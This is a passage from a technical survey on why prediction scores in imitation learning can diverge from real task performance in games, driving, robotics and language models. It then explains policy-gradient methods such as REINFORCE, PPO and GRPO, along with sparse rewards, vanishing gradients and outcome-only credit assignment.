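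A control experiment supports the proposed explanation. Dhanakshirur and colleagues removed the written reasoning from GSM8K, so that each problem had only one acceptable output. The penalty then gave no reliable gain, and at its strongest it cut accuracy from 11.2% to 5.6%. The results give less support to the formal theory, which favours penalties that approximate the number of answers with nonzero probability. The versions closest to this did badly, and one of them cut accuracy on GSM8K from 47% without a penalty to 19%.

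### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Even a perfect imitator inherits the demonstrator's errors. If a demonstrator gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time and a single error ruins the result, both the demonstrator and a perfect imitator succeed in 67% of their runs. More recordings make an imitator reproduce the errors more faithfully.

If the demonstrator's errors are rare slips, the most probable action at each step is still the right one, and an imitator that always takes it would succeed every time. But if the demonstrator consistently gets one step wrong, the imitator will too, and nothing in the recordings marks that step as an error.

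Some flawed demonstrations are more useful than perfect ones. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) describes a robot trained on demonstrations in which people dropped objects, bumped the arm into shelves and failed to grasp things. They usually tried to correct these errors, and the researchers kept all the recordings, including the failures. The robot learned to correct its own mistakes. This evidence comes from observing the robot's behaviour rather than from a controlled comparison, but it fits with the benefits of Pomerleau's shifted images and of noise added during recording, which also show the learner how to get back on course.

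### Which failures more data or a larger model can fix

| Problem | More recordings of the same kind | A larger model | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate matches the demonstrator | No | Yes, if it can represent the demonstrator | A more robust loss, which helps only partly |
| An input gives the answer away | Sometimes | Not by itself | Remove the input, query the demonstrator or compare returns |
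| The demonstrator has hidden information | No | No | Reveal the information, or have the demonstrator label the learner's own runs |
| Actions are real numbers | Yes, but the number needed can grow exponentially with $H$ | No | Action chunking, or noise during recording |
| Many answers are correct | Yes, if they include varied answers to the same questions | Not by itself | An entropy penalty, or a verifier |
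| The demonstrator makes systematic mistakes | No | No | A better demonstrator, or a reward |

Querying the demonstrator helps when it knows the right action and the recordings fail to show it, but not when it makes systematic mistakes, because it would give the same wrong answer again. A reward can expose those mistakes, but it cannot replace information the learner needs before it acts. In the two-box problem, no training method can raise the learner's chance of finding the prize on its first try above one half.

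## Measured gaps between prediction scores and task performance

Theory can show that an agent with low prediction error may still perform poorly, but it takes experiments to measure how often this happens. Researchers score the same agents on how well they predict recorded actions and on how well they perform when they act. In experiments with game-playing agents, self-driving cars, robots and language models, the two scores sometimes agree closely and sometimes rank agents in opposite orders.

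### Go and chess

In AlphaGo, small gains in how accurately a network predicted human moves came with large gains in playing strength. This relationship did not hold for AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned only from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero was learning a different kind of strategy than humans use. Prediction accuracy counts every departure from the human move as an error, even when the departure is a better move.

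Agreement with a much stronger player's moves is a better guide to playing strength. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 10 million games in which the leading chess program Stockfish had evaluated the possible moves. The networks played the move with the best predicted chance of winning, without looking further ahead. Larger networks chose Stockfish's preferred move more often and also played better. The largest reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

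Even so, the network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When several moves all had a predicted winning chance of nearly 100%, it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. This problem barely affects a score for individual moves, because each move is almost as good as the best one.

### Driving along a recording and driving for real

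Driving researchers call the two kinds of test open-loop and closed-loop. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark built from recorded drives, defines both. In an *open-loop* test, the planner proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive but never controls the car, and the score measures how well the proposals mimic the human driver. In a *closed-loop* test, a controller follows each proposal, so the car can leave the recorded path and the planner has to continue from wherever it ends up. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. Repeating the recorded movements is simpler, but another vehicle may then hit the car when the car is not where the human driver was.

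An early comparison found a weak link between prediction error and driving performance. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks in a simulator, varying the data, design and loss. They tested the networks at several stages of training, with 25 trips per test, and focused on the half with the lowest squared steering error. In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between that error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in magnitude, where 1 would be perfect. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large but brief steering mistake in a turn, which hardly affects the average error over a whole drive.

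Codevilla and colleagues strengthened the relationship in two ways, by changing the test recordings and by changing the error measure. Adding noise to the steering during recording, so that the car had to recover, raised the correlation to 0.54, and including images from side cameras raised it to 0.77. Both methods are also used in training to help imitators learn to recover. On the original recordings, measuring the share of frames with a large error relative to the correct steering angle gave a correlation of 0.64. When the researchers used this measure to choose the best training setting, they found the best driver in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 6 when they used squared error.

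The study also tested networks on recordings of real driving, where they had to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. The best network was 83% accurate overall and the worst 78%. In turns, their accuracies were 51% and 32%, a much larger difference than the overall figures show.

Five years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two scores could point in opposite directions. They tested planners on the nuPlan benchmark, where every score is out of 100:

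| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, choosing among simulated plans | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned later path | 84 | 93 | 92 |

IDM is a set of rules, over twenty years old, for following a lane and keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. It may choose a different lane from the human driver, which lowers its open-loop score but doesn't make it less safe. PDM-Open is a small network that takes as input only the centre of the lane and the car's own motion. It predicts the human's path well when it starts from the human's position, but when it drives, its errors accumulate and the car can eventually leave the road.

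The two scores also depend on different parts of the plan. The open-loop score covers eight seconds, whereas the controller in the simulator uses only the first two. PDM-Hybrid therefore keeps PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and uses a network to adjust the rest. This doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that the reactive traffic in nuPlan follows rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. This advantage cannot explain most of the gap in Dauner and colleagues' results, because IDM's lead over PDM-Open was slightly larger when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

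Newer open-loop tests do more than compare a plan with the human's path. NAVSIM, now the main one, simulates a four-second plan and scores whether the car would hit anything or leave the road, and how far it would get. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with scores on a closed-loop benchmark and found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. The distance between planned and human paths was a worse predictor. Among seven methods, the one with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score.

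The main exception to the agreement was SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. With only eight methods, one exception matters a good deal. The figures also come from different papers, which may not have tested identical versions of each model.

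Models that score well on NAVSIM can also make basic driving errors. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) collected 269 junction turns from three realistic closed-loop simulators. Four leading models planned 86–95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM's recorded frames. When the same models had to drive in the simulators, they completed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%. The models most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Only about one failure in ten was an at-fault collision with another vehicle.

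Gao and colleagues traced many failures to small errors in the direction the car was facing. They reran turns that three models had completed, but rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. Each model was vulnerable to rotation in only one direction, which made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs.

They then took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error. The corrections were typically less than 2°, but they fixed 36 of the turns. Rotations of the same size in random directions fixed three. An error this small is easy to miss in a score for a single plan.

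Training a model on states it reached itself improved its driving, as the theory of DAgger predicts. Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters of a model designed only to keep to its lane. Training on recorded driving raised its success rate on turns in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and further training with DAgger in that simulator raised it to 76%. In a second simulator, where it had not been trained, the model completed 56% of turns, while DrivoR, which has a higher NAVSIM score (93.7 against 88.5), completed 38%.

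### A robot arm that never starts

Mandlekar and colleagues reported a similar problem with robots in 2021, in the study that introduced robomimic, a collection of tools and data for robot imitation. They compared *checkpoints*, copies of a network saved during training. The checkpoint with the lowest *validation loss*, or loss on unseen demonstrations, could perform 50–100% worse than the best one, as Cowling (2026) recounts in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*

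Cowling tested newer policies on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, and four kinds of policy learned the task from 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling measured the error in their actions on 25 unseen demonstrations and compared it with their success in 930 attempts in total. More demonstrations reduced the error and raised the success rate for every kind of policy. But among policies of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better. Noise explains some of this, since most checkpoints had only ten attempts.

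When different kinds of policy were compared at 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors generally succeeded less often. A *diffusion policy*, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Cowling measured this policy's error over the next 24 steps and another's over the next 100, which explains part of the reversal because errors grow further into the future.

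The diffusion policy performed poorly mainly because the arm never moved in 96% of its attempts. The demonstrations began with a short pause, during which the correct action was to stay still. A policy that never starts moving predicts these frames very well, and the demonstrations contain no examples of what to do if the arm has failed to start. This failure resembles that of the driving policy that repeats its previous action. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while the error on unseen demonstrations rose slightly.

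The robot's room was also darker than during the recordings. The same diffusion policies started in 2 of 50 attempts in the dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Unseen demonstrations recorded in the original lighting could not reveal this sensitivity to lighting either.

The fairest comparison is between two pretrained policies, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, because Cowling scored both over 50 steps:

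| Policy, with 200 demonstrations | Action error | Success in all attempts | Success when the arm started |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.98 | 38% | 71% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5.11 | 73% | 73% |

Almost all of the difference in success comes from how often the arm started.

Diffusion policies and SmolVLA are trained to repair demonstrations corrupted with noise. The loss measures how well the network does this at every noise level, not how good the final action is. In Cowling's training runs, the loss on unseen demonstrations (the validation loss) rose to between two and five times its initial value, while the error in the final actions stayed about level or fell, by up to 29%. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its planned length.

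### Models of the environment

Some agents that learn without imitation also depend on a prediction score. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, the agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then uses it to compare possible plans. The trainer usually fits the model by maximum likelihood, although the model's purpose is to help the agent earn a high return.

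Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that models with more accurate one-step predictions did not always lead to better control. In one experiment, they started with a model that let an agent balance a pole on a cart, then searched for and found changes to the model's parameters that reduced the agent's reward while keeping the likelihood high.

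As in decision-focused learning, errors matter where they change which plan looks best. Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight to training data close to a good trajectory. This requires at least a rough idea of a good trajectory, which may not be available at the start.

### Several attempts at one question

With language models, the relationship between prediction scores and task performance depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning When Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Feng Chen, Raventos and colleagues found that longer training on log-loss could reduce pass@k on mathematics problems. They attributed this to overconfidence. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer gains little from further attempts if that answer is wrong.

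A model that does better than another with one attempt per question can do much worse with several. For example, a model that repeats its answer on every attempt at a question, and is right on half of the questions, solves 50% of them with either one attempt or 16. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt at any question solves 20% with one attempt and $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%, with 16.

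Feng Chen and colleagues' remedy was a loss that limits the model's confidence. Dhanakshirur and colleagues did roughly the opposite, using an entropy penalty to raise the success rate of single answers. The two results are compatible because they concern different numbers of attempts. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only pass@1, leaving open whether their penalty would still help a model that can try many times.

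### When the two scores move together

Some of the best evidence that prediction scores can track performance comes from the driving company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one basic design on 447,000 hours of driving. The models predicted the movements of several road users as sequences of tokens and were trained to minimize log-loss, which fell in a regular way as training computation increased. They then adapted models from this series to drive in 30-second closed-loop simulations, and the number of failures fell in a similar way with more training computation.

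Earlier studies mostly compared models that differed in design, size and training objective at once. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that these differences obscured the relationship between prediction scores and task performance, whereas their own study changed only the scale. However, they counted a simulation as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of these three conditions measure resemblance to the human, so some agreement with log-loss was likely from the start.

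In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with robot hands. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. Each doubling of the data reduced the loss on unseen video by about 0.002. After further training on robot demonstrations, the models' average score on five tasks, including sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps, was 0.30 with the least video and 0.71 with the most.

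It is less clear whether a developer could use the loss to choose between two models. Zheng and colleagues compared five amounts of data and found that the loss and the robot's performance both improved as the amount increased. In Cowling's experiment, the error and the success rate also improved with more demonstrations, but the error did not help to choose between policies trained on the same demonstrations. The improvement in both scores is good evidence for using more data, but weaker evidence that the loss can replace tests on the robot.

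Prediction error and task success can disagree even across scale. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 robot policies in simulation, grouped so that the policies in each group differed in only one respect. For five policies trained for different numbers of steps, ranking by average error matched ranking by success exactly. For five trained on different amounts of data, the ranking was almost reversed, so that lower error tended to accompany lower success. This second result is the opposite of what robomimic and *EgoScale* would suggest.

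Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to averaging errors across frames. A robot moving a bottle can carry it along many different paths but has to grasp it precisely. The carrying takes up most of the recording, and a policy that chooses a different path has a large error there even if the path is just as good. A small improvement on ordinary frames can also hide a serious mistake on critical ones. If 2% of frames are critical, a policy with an error of 0.9 on ordinary frames and 4 on critical ones has an average error of 0.96. A policy with an error of 1 on every frame has a higher average, even though its error on critical frames is a quarter as large.

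Huang and colleagues addressed this by measuring the error only during critical intervals, such as grasps. An AI model identified these intervals from the recordings, without any examples for the particular task. They also allowed for small differences in timing and combined successive predictions as the robot does in use. Across all 27 policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. Among the policies that differed in the amount of data, it changed from +0.90 to −0.70. Choosing the policy with the lowest ordinary error would have given a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best, whereas choosing by the new measure would have given the best policy.

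On real robots the improvement was less consistent, especially when different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. A policy that had learned one person's style could then have a high error without performing badly. The new measure still relies on states that the demonstrator reached, so it would not detect an arm that never starts. When Cowling left out the attempts in which SmolVLA's arm stayed still, even the ordinary error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

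## How reinforcement learning optimises the outcome, and what that costs

Prediction error is an unreliable guide to performance largely because it is measured on states that somebody else's actions produced. RL avoids this by training on runs that the agent produces itself. But a trainer usually cannot calculate how the result of a run would change if the network's parameters moved slightly. A verifier returns pass or fail, which has no slope, and a physical environment has no formula to differentiate. Policy gradient methods get around this by differentiating the probability of each run instead of its result.

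### From expected return to a gradient

Let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and let $R(\tau)$ be its return. Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each trajectory is, but not what it earns, so

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)$$

The second step uses the *log-derivative trick*, $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, which is a rearrangement of the chain rule for the logarithm. It turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own trajectories, which the trainer can estimate by sampling a few.

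As in the analysis of log-loss, the environment's contribution to a trajectory's probability does not depend on the policy, so it drops out of the gradient of the logarithm. This leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The trainer has to run the environment but doesn't need a model of it. The verifier only has to provide the number $R(\tau)$, so it can be any program or a person.

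Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and $z$ is the log-odds of a correct answer. The derivative of the log-probability of its answer with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for a right answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average gradient estimate is $p(1-p)$, the same weight as in the exact policy gradient for a classifier. Sampling therefore estimates a gradient that already made learning slow in classification, and adds noise to it.

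### REINFORCE and the baseline

Williams's REINFORCE applies the formula directly. For a language model, the steps are:

1. Take a batch of prompts and let the current model write one or more responses to each.
2. Score every response.
3. For each response, compute the gradient of its log-probability, summed over its tokens, and multiply by the score.
4. Average the results over the batch and move the parameters a small step in that direction.
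5. Discard the responses and start again with the updated model.

The raw estimate can be very noisy. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one scoring 11 and the other 10. The first answer gives a gradient estimate of $0.5\times11=5.5$ and the second gives $-0.5\times10=-5$. Their average, 0.25, is the correct gradient, but each sample is about twenty times too large and half of them have the wrong sign.

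The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the score. Subtracting the average, 10.5, gives $0.5\times0.5$ for the first answer and $-0.5\times-0.5$ for the second. Both equal 0.25, so in this case the noise disappears entirely. A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action, because action probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

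For the same reason, the trainer can weight each action by only the rewards that follow it.

The average score is a convenient baseline but not always a good one. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the success rate is 90%, using the average as the baseline makes single-sample estimates noisier than using no baseline.

The ideal weight for an action is its *advantage*, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where both values assume that the current policy makes all later choices. The advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. RL algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and in how many updates they make with each batch.

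### Reusing samples with PPO

Discarding every response after one update wastes data, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking many plain policy gradient steps on the same data often damages the policy. The data come from the old policy and become less relevant as the policy moves away from it.

*Importance weighting* partly corrects for using samples from the old policy. If the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the trainer gives that sample a weight of 1.5. The objective is the average of $r_t(\theta)\hat A_t$ over the old samples, where $r_t(\theta)$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The weighting corrects for the change in action probabilities, but the states still come from the old policy, so the objective approximates expected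 return only while the two policies are close.

PPO discourages large changes by *clipping* the ratio. It maximises the average of this quantity over the old samples:

$$L_t(\theta)=\begin{cases}\hat A_t\,\min\big(1+\epsilon,\ r_t(\theta)\big) & \text{if } \hat A_t\ge 0\\[4pt] \hat A_t\,\max\big(1-\epsilon,\ r_t(\theta)\big) & \text{if } \hat A_t<0\end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a typical choice, it works as follows:

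| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the objective | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pushes it up |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | None, since it has already risen enough |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Pushes it up, undoing a move in the wrong direction |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | None, since it has already fallen enough |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Pushes it down, undoing a move in the wrong direction |

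Each round of PPO collects new data with the current policy, estimates the advantages, and then makes several passes of gradient ascent on the clipped objective. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The version clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Versions that instead penalised the KL divergence from the old policy averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, mainly because it did much worse than random on one task.

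To estimate advantages, PPO trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict the return from each state. If it predicts that a half-finished answer has a 30% chance of passing, and 80% after the next sentence, that sentence gets a credit of 0.5. In the simplest version, with no discounting, the credit at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is now the reward at that step. These credits add up to the final return minus the initial prediction, so the value function divides one result among many steps. PPO usually blends $\delta_t$ with later credits, to depend less on any single prediction.

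### GRPO and the comparison of answers

For a language model, the value function is typically another network about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, since a reward that arrives only at the last token gives little guidance about the earlier ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers to the same question and score each one.
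2. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Use the result as the advantage of every token in that answer.
4. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, plus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, which changes the objective as well as the noise.

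GRPO saves the memory and computation of a value network but needs more samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that trainers often run it with far more answers per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers for each of about 144,000 questions, or about 9.2 million answers per pass through the questions. SFT needs as few as one recorded answer per question.

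### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

The updates for SFT and RL contain the same gradient:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrator}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{RL:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) identifies two differences between reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL trains on answers sampled from the model itself, and it weights each answer by an advantage, which can be negative. If the weight is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, RL amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

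In the earlier arithmetic example, one model nearly always replies "It comes to 102" where the recorded answer is "The answer is 102". SFT makes it change its wording, but RL with a verifier does not, since nearly all its answers earn the same reward. If the model instead usually replies "The answer is 103" and gives the correct number a probability of only 10%, RL pushes it towards 102, but more weakly than SFT does. The average push on the log-odds of the correct number is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, compared with 0.9 for SFT.

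A negative weight lowers the probability of the sampled answer, but the verifier does not indicate what should replace it. With a softmax, penalising one token raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the next most likely token is also wrong, its score rises most at first. Training may then have to penalise several wrong answers before the right one becomes likely, whereas a demonstration raises the right token's probability immediately.

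### When success is rare

RL cannot learn from successes that never appear in its samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail with probability $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. All the scores are then equal, so every advantage in GRPO is zero.

| Success rate | No success in 16 attempts | No success in 64 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
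| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 2,995 |

A model that solves a problem 99% of the time passes all 16 attempts 85% of the time. When it does, there are also no differences between attempts to learn from, though there is less to gain.

With a 1% success rate and 16 attempts per problem, only about 38 problems in a batch of 256 give any signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes storing the samples with nonzero advantages and updating the model only when there are enough to fill a batch. The trainer still has to generate about 108 answers for each problem that contributes.

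Success can be far rarer when it depends on a long series of choices. If a lock opens only after 20 correct choices between two buttons, an agent pressing at random opens it about once in a million tries. Finding behaviour worth reinforcing is the problem of *exploration*. If a light showed whether each press was right, the agent could find the combination with at most 20 wrong presses, and a single demonstration would reveal it with none.

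A common technique is to add an entropy bonus, which stops the policy from settling on a few actions too early. This helps when good actions are only slightly less likely than the ones the agent takes, but it does little for the lock, where the agent already chooses at random. Language models largely avoid the problem because pretraining and SFT already make at least some correct answers reasonably likely.

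### Gradients that vanish without any sampling noise

One might hope that enough computation would solve the problem, because with enough samples the estimated gradient approaches the true one. But the true gradient can itself be close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt $x$,

$$\|\nabla V(x;\theta)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\cdot \mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

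where $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on that prompt, $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and $\mathrm{STD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. If nearly all the responses earn the same reward, the gradient is small, whether that reward is high or low. PPO has the same problem. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, do not fix it, because they rescale the batch as a whole and such prompts still contribute little compared with the others.

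The one-question model shows how much time this can cost. When a success does occur, it pushes the log-odds by $1-p$, exactly as a demonstration would, but it occurs only a fraction $p$ of the time. Training with exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to reach a 50% success rate is:

| Initial success rate | Time with log-loss | Time with the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13 |
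| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

If time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, each tenfold drop in the initial success rate adds about 2.3 to the time for log-loss but multiplies the time for the policy gradient by nearly ten. Razin and colleagues similarly prove that, for linear models on simplified data, RL takes time at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while SFT takes time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$.

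They then looked for the effect in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation tasks. In three of them, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied. One was ToTTo, where the model has to describe a table in one sentence. The pretrained models often continued the input instead of doing the task, so nearly everything they wrote scored equally badly. The more common such prompts were, the worse RL did compared with SFT.

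That comparison could reflect poor exploration instead of vanishing gradients. To separate the two, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They trained each network to spread its probability over certain labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. RL failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while SFT did so quickly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related result for sampled gradients, in which REINFORCE made no meaningful progress on ImageNet from a low initial success rate, even with very many samples per image.

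A little SFT before RL helps a great deal. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a text, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all did worse than plain RL. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the labelled examples for 40% of the usual steps was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. These were small models from 2019 and 2020. Modern models follow instructions much better from the start, so RL alone should struggle on fewer ordinary prompts, but it should still struggle on tasks that a model almost never solves.

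### One reward for thousands of tokens

Even when some attempts succeed, the trainer has to work out which actions were responsible. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits on average when 1% of attempts succeed, for an answer that may contain thousands of tokens.

*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, regardless of its contribution. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the correction. If the model reasons correctly until the last step and a slip there makes the answer wrong, GRPO penalises the correct steps too.

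These errors average out over many samples, but the number required grows with the length of the answer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 independent choices between two equally likely options, each choice with its own parameter, and only the first choice affects whether it succeeds. With a baseline of one half, every sample pushes the first parameter by 0.25 in the right direction and each of the other 999 by 0.25 in a random direction. After averaging 100 samples, each random push is down to about 0.025, but together the random pushes have a length of about 0.79, roughly three times that of the useful push. Making the two equal takes about 1,000 samples, or about 10,000 if the agent makes 10,000 choices.

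In this example, the random updates to the other choices do not lower the reward, because those choices do not affect it. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many choices, so noise from irrelevant tokens can also disturb the relevant ones.

More detailed feedback can reduce the noise. PPO's value function provides such feedback if its predictions are good. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the current and later steps. Such scores are expensive to collect from people, so it matters how much a trainer loses by doing without them.

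### What outcome-only feedback can achieve in theory

Theory gives a surprisingly favourable answer for some tasks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of $n$ recorded runs, each labelled only with its total reward. Their method converts these totals into rewards for individual steps:

1. Split the recordings into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a reward function $\hat r(s,a)$ whose sum over each run is as close as possible to the recorded total.
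3. Use $\hat r$ to label every step in the second half.
4. Run any RL algorithm that expects a reward at each step.

When different runs pass through the same states, it is hard for $\hat r$ to get the totals right and the steps wrong, for example by giving 5 too much to one step and 5 too little to another. Suppose there are two ways to reach a junction and two ways to leave it. If $\hat r$ gets the total right for all four routes, it must make the same error on both ways in and the opposite error on both ways out. These errors cancel on every route, so they do not affect which route looks best.

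Jia and colleagues prove that, if the total reward is at most 1, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. $C$ measures how well the recordings cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the recordings show it. Earlier analyses used the corresponding ratio for whole runs, which can be exponentially larger. If the recordings come from 20 random choices between two actions, and the choices do not affect the next state, the ratio for any particular sequence is $2^{20}$, about a million, but $C$ is only 2. Apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$, outcome-only feedback is then no worse than a reward at every step.

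This does not carry over directly to language models. A language model's state contains everything written so far, so two different texts never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is then essentially the ratio for whole runs. Outcome feedback can still work if that ratio is small, which depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. If a model already solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy that keeps only its correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, so the ratio is 10. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the ratio is a million.

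The problem is harder when an agent has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Fan Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that repeatedly tries the policy with the highest plausible return, given the results so far. The number of runs it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times a measure of how varied the reachable states and actions are. The algorithm also has to solve an optimisation problem that is impractical for large networks, although a simpler version works when the environment is deterministic.

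They also prove that outcome-only feedback is sometimes exponentially worse than feedback after each step. Their example has two steps, known dynamics and a reward that depends on $d$ unknown parameters. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with $d$. Credit assignment can therefore be hard even when the horizon is short.

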